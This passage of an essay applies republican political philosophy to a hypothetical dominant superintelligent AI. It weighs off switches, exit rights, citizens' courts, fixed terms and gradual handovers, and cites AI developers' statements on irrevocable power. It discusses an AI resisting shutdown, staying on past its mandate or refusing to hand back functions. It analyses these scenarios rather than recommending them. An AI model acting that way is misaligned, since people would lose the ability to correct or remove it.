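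A dominant AI could enforce such limits without risking falling behind a rival. It could reserve the courts and councils for people, even if machines would run them better. But people would have even less to bargain with. The AI wouldn't need their labour or taxes, so a general strike wouldn't hurt it. People would keep their courts and councils only as long as letting them do so served the AI's goal.

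### Four ways to limit the AI

Republican philosophers hold that people can lessen a master's domination only by curbing his power or depending on him less. If people could really stop or overrule the AI, it would no longer be dominant, and it could no longer guarantee the protections that relied on its being unstoppable. If they couldn't, any limit on its power would depend on the AI's willingness to respect that limit.

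People could have a right to contest the AI's reading of what they want, for example before a citizens' court. If the court can only ask the AI to reconsider, the AI is still dominant. The European Union has a procedure of this kind. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed law on collective action, which was enough to make the European Commission review it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but Rost notes that it cited a lack of support among the member states' governments and did not say the parliaments were right. The objection succeeded partly because other powerful bodies also opposed the law, and nobody would have comparable power over a dominant AI.

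If the court's rulings bind the AI, it is no longer dominant in the matters they cover, and people lose its protection wherever the court makes a mistake. If the court wrongly blocked a sea wall, for example, the town could flood. The builders could let the court overrule the AI's attempts to steer people but not its emergency measures, though someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. The judges would also need their own way to check the AI's claims, or their power to overrule it would mean little.

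*A right to leave.* If the woman can move somewhere that the AI doesn't govern, she doesn't have to live with its mistakes about her. But the right is of little use if leaving means giving up too much. Pettit argues that attaching a penalty to an option replaces it with a different one. If the AI withdraws the woman's medicine when she goes, she can no longer simply leave, only leave and fall ill. She must also be able to manage without the AI, so years of deferring to it could make her unable to leave even if it does nothing to stop her.

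If the AI could follow her but chooses not to, it is still dominant and has only given her another protected sphere. If her new home is beyond its reach, the AI isn't dominant there and can't stop the inhabitants from enslaving one another or building a rival AI, which might endanger everyone who stayed behind.

If people hold an off switch, whether the AI is still dominant depends on why it wouldn't stop them from using it. Rost considers three possible reasons: the AI values accepting correction, its design makes resistance impossible, or it isn't capable enough to resist. The AI is still dominant if only its values hold it back, but not if its design or limited abilities do. However, nobody has shown how to design a superintelligent AI that can't resist, and an AI too weak to resist was never dominant.

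A working off switch for the AI gives power to whoever holds it. If any one of nine people can use the switch, and each has a 2% chance per year of using it by mistake or under threat, there is about a 17% chance that the AI will be wrongly shut off in a given year. If all nine must agree, and each recognises a real emergency nine times out of ten, they will act in only 39% of emergencies. Requiring any five of the nine to agree would make both kinds of error much rarer if their mistakes were independent, but any five who agreed would then hold enormous power over everyone else.

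While the AI was off, nothing would hold back the storms, plagues or rival AIs it had been preventing. People who relied on it for food might never dare to turn it off.

The AI's guardianship could end on a fixed date. The Roman Republic similarly appointed a dictator in emergencies for at most six months, with a mandate to preserve the constitution, not alter it. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, resolved a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the institution's success to conditions that a superintelligent AI might not meet. The dictator's advantage over other people was limited, he belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and he would have faced consequences if he hadn't. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to grow and persist, as they often did in the twentieth century.

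With a fixed end date, everyone would know if the AI broke its terms by staying on, though they might be unable to do anything about it. This is a clear advantage over CEV's own plan, under which the AI judges when people are ready to vote. But if the AI did leave on that date, people would lose its protection whether they were ready or not, and anyone planning to attack them would know when to start.

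The builders could make the guardianship lapse unless people voted at regular intervals to renew it. But an AI that had governed well would probably keep winning, especially among voters who had forgotten how to manage without it. If each renewal had a 95% chance of passing, the AI would have about a 60% chance of winning ten in a row. Rost adds that legislatures might keep giving such an AI new responsibilities because it had handled the old ones so well. Even if each transfer were democratic, the legislatures could end up with very little to decide.

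A gradual handover would reduce some of these risks. The AI could return one area of government every ten years, starting with those where mistakes do the least harm, and it would still be there to help repair them. The townspeople would run their harbour for decades before they had to run their own defences. They would lose some protection early, but they would get used to making decisions again. If the AI refused to return the harbour, they would learn early not to rely on its promise to return the rest.

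### Developers' statements on irrevocable power

AI developers have begun to address lasting transfers of power in their documents on how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic wrote that it expected to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grew. It considered granting them "irrevocable forms of high-stakes power" a much larger step that called for "extreme caution", and it wanted to avoid this for now wherever possible. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its Model Spec that "humanity should be in control of how AI is used".

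Both positions count against launching anything like CEV today, because people could not turn it off once it had started. Anthropic's wording leaves open whether such a step might be right later. The companies can also revise these documents on their own. Unless laws or outside bodies hold them to what they wrote, the public depends on their continued good intentions, the kind of dependence republicans object to.
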